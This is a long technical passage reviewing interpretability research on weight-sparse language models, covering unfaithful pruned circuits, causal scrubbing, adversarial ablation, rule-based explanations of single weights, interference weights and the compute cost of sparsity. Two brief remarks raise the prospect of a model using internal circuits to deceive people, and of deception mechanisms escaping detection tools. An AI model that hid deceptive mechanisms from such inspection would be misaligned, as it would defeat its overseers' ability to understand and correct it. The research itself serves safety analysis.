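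Drori had reason to expect this, because earlier researchers had got good results on vision tasks just by masking parts of networks with random weights. A commenter objected that anyone who searches through enough random scraps of metal will find one that works as a screw, but that this doesn't stop people from working out what a real screw is for. That is true, but a person reading a circuit has to know whether the model really uses it or whether the search just found something that happens to work.

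The real pronoun circuit was also misleading. It uses a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends equally to every token, and with seven tokens the name gets about 14% of the attention. The circuit still works because pruning kept only value channels that are strongly active on names and barely active on anything else, so their average contains little except information about the name. A person reading this circuit would conclude that the head attends to all tokens equally, when attending selectively is an important part of what it does in the full model.

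Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One node in the two-name circuit is negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full one. This change is mild, since the node is apparently higher for male names in both models. Two other examples are worse. In the pruned model, one node's value at the last token indicates the gender of the first name and helps choose between "him" and "her", but in the full model that value doesn't depend on the first name at all. Another node detects questions only in the pruned model. These labels don't meet the definition of readable used here, because they don't predict what the nodes do in the full model, which is the one people want to understand.

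### Right answers for the wrong reason

Drori's last test shows how an unfaithful circuit leads to wrong predictions. In the two-name task, the model should continue a sentence like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules work on all of these sentences: use the pronoun that matches the first name, or use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. If the second name is Alex instead of Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second rule gives "her".

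The full model in this test gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points. In many of the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15, the pruned circuit followed only the second rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

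The full model may also contain a weak version of the second rule, which could explain why it does slightly worse when the genders match. If so, the search found a real but minor part of the model and left out the part that usually determines the answer. Either way, a reader of the circuit would predict "her" where the full model usually favours "him".

Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning data would probably remove this error, but a researcher would have to think of the second rule first to know they were needed. The variation between runs is easier to detect. Pruning the same model with the same settings produced circuits that behaved in opposite ways on new sentences, so a single run is weak evidence about the model's mechanism.

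### How normalization makes small circuits look stronger

Part of the problem comes from the model's last normalization step, which divides the residual stream by its typical size before the model computes its final scores.

Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.5 to the evidence for the correct pronoun, for a total of 10. If the typical size of the residual stream is 5, normalization turns this into $10/5 = 2$. In a choice between two pronouns, a lead of 2 gives the correct one a probability of 88%.

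Suppose pruning keeps only two of the 20 nodes. They add 1 instead of 10, but setting almost everything else to zero also shrinks the residual stream. If its typical size is now 0.5, dividing by it gives $1/0.5 = 2$, and the probability is still 88%. The two nodes seem to be enough for the task, although they supply only a tenth of the evidence in the full model.

To remove this effect, Drori recorded the number the full model divides by on each input and used it in the circuit. In the example, the two nodes would then give $1/5 = 0.2$, a probability of only 55%, so the search would have to keep more nodes. In the experiment, circuits did become much larger at the same loss.

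Freezing the normalization did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. It made them better at same-gender sentences in the model with 3,072 entries in its residual stream, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggested that luck with the pruning settings might explain it, because each set of 100 runs shared settings chosen by a single search.

### Are the published Python circuits affected?

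Drori concluded that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. This is a fair reading, but the case for sparse training is hard to separate from the pruning algorithm. The main evidence that sparse training helps is that pruning finds circuits in sparse models that are a sixteenth the size of those in dense models, and that comparison relied on the same kind of search. A search that required faithfulness might enlarge the dense and sparse circuits by different amounts. Drori therefore suggests repeating the comparison with a better pruning algorithm.

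Gao and colleagues freeze ablated nodes at their averages, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. A commenter who had run similar experiments had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Zeros would probably shrink the residual stream more than averages do, so the normalization effect may be weaker in Gao and colleagues' Python circuits. However, they also rescale a pruned circuit's final scores after the search, which could compensate for missing evidence in a similar way.

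The circuits from Gao and colleagues passed a necessity test, which rules out a circuit made of nodes the model doesn't need. The test doesn't show that the nodes work the same way in the circuit as in the full model. For example, the value channels in Drori's pronoun circuit probably matter in the full model too, so the circuit might well pass this test despite its missing attention pattern.

The bracket circuit has stronger support. It also relies on nearly even attention, which pruning produced in Drori's model. But the researchers predicted that a long list would make the full Python model fail by diluting its measure of depth, and they confirmed this in the unpruned model. There would be little reason to expect this dilution if the full model's attention were not roughly even. Drori's bad circuits would not have allowed such a successful prediction. No comparable test supports the variable-type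 circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues say full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test described by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation of a circuit implies that certain activations could be exchanged for others without changing the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes those exchanges in the full network and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood Research's series of posts *Causal Scrubbing* describes applying the method to a small language model and a network that classifies sequences of parentheses.

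Gao and colleagues describe two parts to the test. First, if two values of a node supposedly mean the same thing, they should be interchangeable. In the string circuit, the "quote type classifier" is positive at a double quote, so replacing its value there with its value at any other double quote should make no difference. Second, if a node is supposedly irrelevant, replacing its value with one from a randomly chosen text should make no difference.

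The second part is stricter than freezing a node at its average. Suppose an excluded node is 0 on half of all texts and 2 on the other half, and a neuron in the circuit activates only when the node is above 1.5. The average is 1, so freezing the node there keeps the neuron off on every input. Using the node's value from a random text instead turns the neuron on half the time, which shows that the node matters.

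This test should also reject the circuit that uses only the second name, even without any same-gender sentences. If that explanation were right, everything the model computes about the first name would be irrelevant, so the tester would replace those activations with ones from other sentences. The full model would then follow the gender of the wrong first name about half the time, and these errors would show that the explanation is false.

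Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits don't fully pass either part of the test. The size of an activation often matters in ways their labels don't cover, and in early experiments the second part was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

They defend using averages by arguing that an unnatural activation should harm performance much more often than it helps. That is probably true of an ablation chosen at random, but a pruning search tries many combinations and keeps the ones that help, so it may select exactly the rare exceptions. The nonsense task shows that a search can succeed this way with zeros. We don't know whether it would succeed as easily with averages.

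Causal scrubbing may also be too strict. Drori found that the circuits omitted most of the 20 or so nodes whose removal did the most damage in the full model. Many of these nodes were active on nearly everything and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they mainly keep other activations in their normal range, much like a constant offset. A circuit that omits them could still describe the interesting part of the computation correctly.

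### Switching excluded parts back on

Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem when pruning other kinds of circuit. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weight matrices into many simple pieces and estimates which pieces the network needs for each token. The commenter suggested testing a circuit by ablating different combinations of the parts outside it, instead of always ablating all of them together.

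This works because of cancellation. In the table of four nodes, the circuit containing only A gave a total of +3 after a female name. If we switch B back on but leave C and D off, the total falls to 0 and the supposed mechanism disappears. The total is also 0 with B, C and D all on, which is the full model. A faithful circuit for a task should give the right answer whichever excluded parts are on.

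Random combinations catch simple cases like this one but can miss larger ones. Suppose that 20 excluded nodes each add 1 to a score and another 20 each subtract 1. The effects of a random half of these nodes will usually nearly cancel. Adversarial ablation instead searches for the most damaging combination, which here switches on only the 20 nodes that subtract, for a total of −20.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this test into the training of a decomposition. Each piece $c$ of the weights has an estimated importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for a given token. The training procedure multiplies the piece by a number $m_c$, which can take any value in the range

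$$g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with an importance of 1 stays on, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between. The network's predictions should hardly change under any permitted combination of settings. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the procedure tests some at random and uses gradients to find others that change the predictions as much as possible. If two pieces cancel each other out, the method has to count both as important, whereas a test that removes them together would miss them.

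Researchers decomposed a dense, four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The decomposition withstood a mild attack but not a strong one. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of pieces, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. It was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gave 67.

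According to Bushnaq and colleagues, complete robustness would not necessarily be a good sign. With enough freedom, the search can break even a faithful circuit by combining small, meaningless effects. The commenter's group limits this by making the search use the same combination for a whole batch of inputs. But it is still unclear how strong an adversarial ablation a faithful circuit should survive.

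A later version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that circuits found with learned on/off switches, the general approach Gao and colleagues use, are very unlikely to survive adversarial ablation. This is an inference from how such methods work, not a test of the Python circuits. Gao and colleagues have released their models and pruned circuits, so other researchers could test this directly.

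### Different methods, different circuits

Methods other than pruning can also have faithfulness problems. Drori expected attribution graphs, which trace influence between features such as those of transcoders, to be more faithful because their construction doesn't directly reward the right answer. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a related failure in a toy network that computes a known logical function. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. The explanation then matches the network's behaviour but hides the intermediate steps.

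*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments differ. Using three published circuits, it finds that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such details.

Sheng and Fu trained models to predict steps of Lean proofs, using three random seeds at each of five levels of sparsity. To study how much the extraction method matters, they extracted three kinds of circuit from these models. A "core" circuit contains only attention outputs and MLP neurons. A wider version adds the reads, queries, keys, values and writes around them. The third kind, which is closest to the method of Gao and colleagues, is the smallest circuit found whose loss stays within a set limit.

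The kind of circuit affected which models seemed to have the simplest mechanism. After supervised training, Sheng and Fu trained the models further on combined proofs, which use several rules, by reinforcement learning. The supervised training had covered single-rule proofs, combined proofs or both. Averaged over sparsity levels and seeds, the order of circuit sizes for combined proofs was:

| Circuit | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
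|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Single-rule | Combined | Both |
| Loss limit of 0.04 | Both | Single-rule | Combined |
| Loss limits from 0.08 to 0.20 | Single-rule | Both | Combined |

Models trained on both kinds of proof therefore had the smallest circuits by one method and the largest by another. The result for the strictest limit is less reliable, because only 30% of searches found a circuit that met it. The order stayed the same when Sheng and Fu made smaller changes to the method, either by extracting the core circuits again or by treating queries and keys as one kind of node instead of two.

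High overlap between repeated extractions can also be only slightly better than chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from the same model twice, the ten most important groups of connections overlapped by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 75% sparse model, however, choosing groups at random from the available candidates gave about 0.76. The full rankings agreed much better than chance, so the extraction was picking up something stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that separate extractions for one task can give structurally different circuits that are functionally interchangeable.

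For each combined proof, Sheng and Fu kept only the circuits for the single rules it uses and ablated everything else. With the loss-limited circuits, the 75% sparse model retained 96% of its correct predictions. As a control, they kept circuits for the wrong rules, and the model still retained 83%. With random sets of nodes matched for size and layer, it retained 9%. Sheng and Fu suggest that the circuits share parts that handle the problems' common format. If so, most of what makes a circuit sufficient may have little to do with the rule it supposedly explains.

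These circuits are also very large. In the main experiments, circuits with a loss limit of 0.12 contained about 42,000 nodes on average, a quarter of all available nodes. A wrong circuit with only 12 nodes would be much less likely to get so much right.

The extraction did find some nodes with a specific role. In a 75% sparse model after reinforcement learning, Sheng and Fu ablated only the nodes that were in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its single rules. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99%. In the comparable dense model, the same procedure had almost no effect on three of the five tasks, although the model was already doing badly on two of them.

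## How much of a sparse model can be explained without choosing a task?

Under the strictest published test, short written rules explain when a weight matters for about 15% of the nonzero weights in a weight-sparse model trained on Python, and about 10% in one trained on simple stories. Almost no weights in two dense models pass this test. The rules predict where a weight affects the output but not what it computes there, so even the best of these models is far from fully explained.

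### From one task to the whole model

The parts of a circuit for closing strings also process every other kind of text, where they may do something else.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dense language model made by Anthropic. Earlier work had found that this head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Even "links the tokens of a year" is slightly wrong as a description. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, but when the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

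A narrow task can also hide an attention head's more general role. Another head in the same model picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seems to find whatever content the model is about to repeat, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, but they couldn't describe it precisely enough to check it against every example.

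Gao and colleagues hoped that sparse models would let people first match each node to a concept, then find circuits by reading the connections, without choosing a task. They were optimistic about this only for the string circuit.

An account of a whole model has no task score to check it against, so it also needs a standard of success. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which split a dense language model's weights into about 10,000 simple pieces, set four requirements. The pieces must pass the ablation test described earlier, they must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should matter on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. To be readable, the account would also need to describe each piece well enough to predict its behaviour on new text.

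That project only partly met its own requirements. When the researchers kept just the pieces that mattered for each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the method favours pieces that matter on only a few tokens, while any circuits a model used to deceive people might be active much of the time. The worry applies more widely, because something that happens only at the word "import" is much easier to describe than something that happens almost everywhere.

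### Writing a rule for one weight

In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the weight-by-weight comparison of sparse and dense models mentioned earlier, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights across all of a model's training data. They had a language model write a short description of when each weight matters, then tested the description on new text.

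The researchers first ran the model on a large body of text twice, once normally and once with the weight set to zero. They found the tokens where the predictions changed most, keeping enough to cover 90% of the total change. From these examples, the language model wrote 100 candidate rules for each weight. Each rule was a short Python function that returned true or false at each token and could use up to eight tokens on either side. The researchers kept the rule with the best score.

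The score depends on four measurements of the model's loss: $\ell_{\text{on}}$ with the weight intact, $\ell_{\text{off}}$ with it removed everywhere, $\ell_{\text{rule}}$ with it restored only where the rule holds, and $\ell_{\text{else}}$ with it restored only where the rule does not hold. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{rule}} - \ell_{\text{on}}}{\ell_{\text{off}} - \ell_{\text{on}}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{else}} - \ell_{\text{on}}}{\ell_{\text{off}} - \ell_{\text{on}}}$$

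$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Recovery is the share of the damage undone by restoring the weight where the rule holds, and inverse is the share undone by restoring it everywhere else. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75.

Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight intact and 2.010 without it. Restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.002, so recovery is $1 - 0.002/0.010 = 0.8$. Restoring it only where the rule does not hold lowers the loss to 2.009, so inverse is $1 - 0.009/0.010 = 0.1$. The score is the smaller of recovery, 0.8, and one minus inverse, 0.9. The weight therefore scores 0.8 and passes.

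Real weights have much smaller effects, from about 0.001 to less than a millionth. Removing one weight in the Python model changed the loss by 0.0004. The rule for that weight, that the current token is `import` or `from`, had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

A rule that is true at every token is useless but gets a perfect score, because its recovery is 1 and its inverse is 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore rejected any rule that was true at more than half of all tokens. Under this limit, random rules should score no more than about 0.5. For example, a random rule that is true at 40% of tokens would recover about 40% of the damage and its inverse would recover about 60%, for a score of 0.4.

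The limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because restoring a weight where it has no effect doesn't lower the score. If a weight matters only at `import`, the rule "any lower-case word" would score just as well as the exact one, provided it held for fewer than half the tokens. A high score therefore shows that the rule covers nearly all the places where the weight matters, but the rule may also cover places where the weight has no effect. Most of the rules were narrow, however, checking for one token or a small set of tokens.

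### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the method to four models. One was a weight-sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues. Two were story models, one sparse and one dense, that Drori had trained for *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The fourth was Pythia 70M, a small dense model trained on general text.

To check that weights hadn't passed by luck, the researchers rescored each one on ten separate samples of new text. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its score met the threshold and was reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight's.

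| Model | Type | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Python model | Sparse | 15% |
| Story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M | Dense | 0.4% |

The study's published summaries give higher figures. The conference abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones. These are the rates from a single check on new text. Another version of the abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models. The best robust rate is only half of 31%, so this range must also come from a looser standard than the table's.

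The robust rates are more reliable, especially for dense models. In Pythia, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from one sample of text to another, compared with 85–90% in the sparse models. Many of the dense weights that passed a single check evidently did so only because the sample happened to favour them. Repeating the checks therefore lowered all the rates but made the advantage of sparse models clearer.

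The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they learned from the same text. Part of their difference may come from the size of each weight's effect. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so each one tends to have a smaller effect, and numerical noise can hide a very small effect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even for the dense model's weights with large effects, the rules generalized worse to new text.

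The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Across four language models, the pass rate for the same weights varied by up to 30 percentage points, and stronger models generally found more good rules. The four networks ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules. The 15% figure for the Python model therefore better reflects how much current language models could explain with this kind of rule than a property of the network.

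Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that weights of zero are trivially interpretable, so most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. Knowing that a connection is missing is useful, but counting missing connections as explained does little to measure how well the nonzero weights are understood. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, this count would reach 99.9% even if nobody could explain any nonzero weight.

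### When a weight matters and what it computes

A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The rule for the `import` weight, for example, doesn't show what the neuron does with the signal or which predictions become more likely. To find out, we would have to combine the weight with the neuron's other inputs and follow the neuron's output through the rest of the model.

One neuron in the sparse story model shows how such an explanation might begin. It is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", so someone looking only at its activations would call it a speech-verb detector. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six responded to speech verbs and raised the neuron's activation. Others lowered it on mental verbs such as "thought" and "believed", or responded to punctuation. That label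 omits these details. But some of the 20 weights did not pass the test, and the effects of the other 66 were too small to measure.

The rules also do a poor job of capturing the kind of information that makes up a world model. None of them tracked a state across the text, such as whether the current token is inside an open string. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit makes a closing quote less likely while the string is still open. When the rule could use only the current token, the best score was $-0.98$, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Letting the rule use the previous eight tokens as well raised the score to 0.83, but it would still miss a quotation mark that opened the string 20 tokens earlier.

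The method is therefore most likely to miss weights that help the model store information about a situation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest letting the rules refer to the state of a code parser or the output of a probe. This might raise the pass rate, but researchers would again need to know in advance which facts to provide.

### Connections that serve no purpose

Some connections in a dense model may have no explanation because they don't help the model work. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trace these connections to superposition. When concepts share neurons, the connections between them have to share weights too.

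We can see the effect in the earlier example of three colours stored in two neurons. Suppose the network only has to copy each colour from its input to its output. The effect of each colour on each output is then the dot product of their directions:

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

These nine numbers are virtual weights. The network doesn't store them, because they follow from the six numbers in $W$. The three on the diagonal copy each colour. The six values of $-0.5$ connect different colours and are interference weights, which exist only because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions.

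Olah and colleagues think interference may be the main obstacle to reading a whole model's circuits, because interference weights can be as large as useful virtual weights. When they trained two toy networks with different random seeds, the useful weights were large in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic found interference weights in a trained language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to replace its MLP neurons with 4,096 features, then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions, about 331 million in total.

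The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to an output token, it is

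$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\, p(1-p)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the activation at the start of the connection and $p$ is the probability the model gives to the output token. Suppose "IN" is present, so $s = 1$. A weight of 2 that leads to a token with a probability of 0.00001 contributes about 0.00002 to this average. A weight of 0.5 that leads to a token with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.02, a thousand times as much. The weight to "utions" was in fact about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

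A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when researchers remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. In the example, removing the weight of 0.5 would lower the token's probability from 0.2 to about 0.13. The loss would rise by 0.42 when that token is correct and fall by 0.08 when it isn't, so the weight is helpful on average if the token is correct more than about 16% of the time. Most weights help in some places and hurt in others, and it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights.

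The size of a virtual weight did not predict either score well. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and made sense. Another feature responds to newlines in lists of code declarations. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but a second path through attention almost cancelled them. The feature picks out newlines because strong negative weights keep it from activating on other whitespace. Sorting by effectiveness put these negative weights at the top.

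### Is the remainder sparse enough to read?

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them might leave a small set of useful connections that people could read. Turner and colleagues tried this by removing the least effective weights first.

| Share removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

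The model needs surprisingly few of its virtual weights, but even the smallest set in the table is about 17 times the original transformer's parameter count. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse. The calculations also included a correction for the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce, and nobody has explained that part.

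Removing only the harmful weights would not help much either. In the sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, and their total benefit was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones.

The estimate is more hopeful if we count only the most helpful weights. In the sample, about 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, which would correspond to about 8 million weights in the whole model. Reaching 99% would take 13.6% of the weights. However, these figures add up the effects of removing single weights, and removing many at once could do more damage. Finding the right 2.4% would also require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even for this tiny model.

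Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is "still dense in this basis", where the basis is the particular set of tokens and features they used. A different set of units might need far fewer connections. Suppose that any of 1,000 nouns makes any of 1,000 verbs more likely by the same amount. Connecting every noun directly to every verb takes a million weights. Adding one unit for "noun" and another for "verb" reduces this to 2,001: one from each noun to the noun unit, one between the two units, and one from the verb unit to each verb. Better units could therefore improve readability more than better pruning, but the researchers have not yet found them.

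Discarding interference weights altogether may also be unwise. Olah and colleagues note that these weights are real connections and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. The weight from "IN" to "utions" hardly matters on ordinary text, but an attacker might find a prompt where it matters. Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore such weights in most cases, but are not fully convinced.

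Weight-sparse training instead prevents some interference from arising. If one neuron writes to a few entries of the residual stream and a later neuron reads from none of them, the virtual weight between the two is exactly zero. This may partly explain why rules work better for sparse models. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored a model's stored weights, not its virtual weights, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement comes from reduced interference.

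## Can sparsity be carried over to large, capable models?

Researchers have already carried attention sparsity over to a language model with 7 billion parameters, switching off more than 99% of its attention links with little harm to its predictions. Weight sparsity is much harder to scale up. Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both in training and in use. They have also had trouble keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they still reported this limit in the ICML 2026 version of their paper.

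GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. If a weight-sparse model of the same ability needed 100 to 1,000 times as many, it would take between $3 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{26}$, similar to the largest training runs of the mid-2020s. This is a rough estimate, because the multiplier comes from small models and could be quite different at GPT-3's size.

### Why scattered weights are slow

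Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) are built to do in dense blocks. A GPU copies a tile of neighbouring numbers from main memory into a small, fast on-chip memory, then passes the tile to its Tensor Cores, circuits that specialise in multiplying such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the Tensor Cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other arithmetic circuits.

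Sparse training keeps the largest weights wherever they are in the matrix. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a tile of 128 by 256 weights has about 33 nonzero weights out of 32,768. The GPU can either process the whole tile at full speed, mostly multiplying by zero, or fetch the 33 weights individually and use its slower circuits. Based on raw speed alone, the slower circuits should finish sooner when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they did so only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers is slow too.

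Tensor Cores can also run faster when at least two weights in every group of four are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and the measured gain was usually smaller. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not match a dense chip, because it would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic circuit. That wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic.

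Training is also wasteful because zero weights can become nonzero again, so the algorithm has to compute an update for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that will stay at zero. AdamW stores two running averages per weight, so a model with 1.9 billion weights in total needs 3.8 billion averages, nearly all of them for weights that are zero. When the researchers tried keeping only the most important averages, the model trained less well. The model also becomes sparse only gradually, so it is fairly dense for much of training, which adds to the computation.

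Besides the hardware problem, many neurons die during training, which means they stop activating on any input but still use computation. The search for which weights to keep is also inefficient. A new path through a neuron needs both an input weight and an output weight. Neither is useful alone, so updates that consider each weight separately may never create the path.

Gao and colleagues believe better software could solve many of these problems, but they chose to keep their code easy to change rather than make it fast. The newest published speed-up is far too small to close the gap. Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, a paper for ICML 2026, reports GPU code that makes sparse models with around a billion parameters more than 20% faster. The code also seems to exploit sparse activations rather than sparse weights.

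### Translating between a sparse model and a dense one

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which are learned maps that translate activations between the two models. They placed one bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer.

Each bridge has an encoder that translates from dense to sparse and a linear decoder that translates back. The encoder is a linear map followed by the version of TopK described earlier. A bridge is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder. Its features have to reconstruct the activations, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and also serve as the residual stream of a second model that predicts text.

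Let $h_i^{d}$ and $h_i^{s}$ be the residual streams of the dense and sparse models before layer $i$, and let $f_i$ and $g_i$ be the encoder and decoder there. The first training term is the translation error in both directions:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(f_i(h_i^{d}),\, h_i^{s}\bigr) + \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(g_i(h_i^{s}),\, h_i^{d}\bigr)$$

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. A low error doesn't guarantee a useful translation, because the small part that is wrong could determine the next token. Two more loss terms therefore test the translations by using them to switch models partway through a computation. In one, the dense model processes the text up to layer $i$, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. The other starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Both terms penalize any difference between the hybrid's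 predictions and those of the original dense model. The sparse model is also trained with the usual next-token prediction loss.

Ideally, the two models would be interchangeable at every layer. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to take each layer from one model or the other. To save computation, the training terms cover only the hybrids that switch models once.

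Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by editing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the edit over to the dense one. Suppose the channel's activation at token $t$ is $a_t$ on the actual text and $a_t'$ on a contrasting text. If $x_t$ is what the dense model's next layer reads from the residual stream, the edit is

$$x_t' = x_t + s\,(a_t' - a_t)\,w$$

where $w$ is the decoder's direction for that channel, rescaled because the two models' activations differ in size, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. If the channel is at 1 for a double quote and $-1$ for a single quote, switching from double to single at half strength adds $-w$.

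In the first test, a four-layer dense model had to close a double-quoted string. Its sparse partner had a channel that indicated the type of quote, similar to the one in the string circuit described earlier. When the researchers moved this channel towards its single-quote value, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply.

The second test paired the same dense model with another sparse model. The model should write a colon after `while True` and start a new line after `return True`. One channel in the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. On a line ending in `return True`, the researchers gave this channel the value it has for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. The researchers interpret the edit as partial.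 The dense model may also represent the type of line in ways the edit didn't reach.

These tests show that a concept found in a sparse model can correspond to a usable direction in a dense one. That is encouraging, but linear probes gave researchers the same kind of control over Othello-GPT without a second model. Bridges would be more valuable if they showed that both models compute the concept in the same way. Neither test shows this, and the training terms don't require it, since a sparse layer could turn the right input into the right output by a different method. The evidence is also limited to two hand-picked channels and one small dense model.

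Bridges still require training a sparse model, which takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the compute by training it only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. The sparse model would then have to reproduce much less of what the dense model does, and the result might support a formal argument that the model is safe. But people have to supply the examples, so a sparse model trained on known forms of deception might miss a mechanism that matters only in forms of deception nobody has thought of.

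### Removing attention links after training

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) started with trained language models and made only their attention sparse. It multiplied the ordinary attention weights by the on/off links from SPARTAN, so the original model's weights could still be used. The random choice of links disrupted the models at first, but they recovered after a small number of updates.

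The penalty is on the expected number of links, added up over all layers:

$$\sum_l \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

This penalty counts only direct links, unlike SPARTAN's path penalty. As in SPARTAN, its strength adjusts automatically to keep the prediction loss near a target. Draye and colleagues also found that penalizing differences from the original model's predictions helped. They retrained all the weights of GPT-2, but for the larger OLMo-7B they trained only a small correction to the weights, which takes much less compute.

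| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

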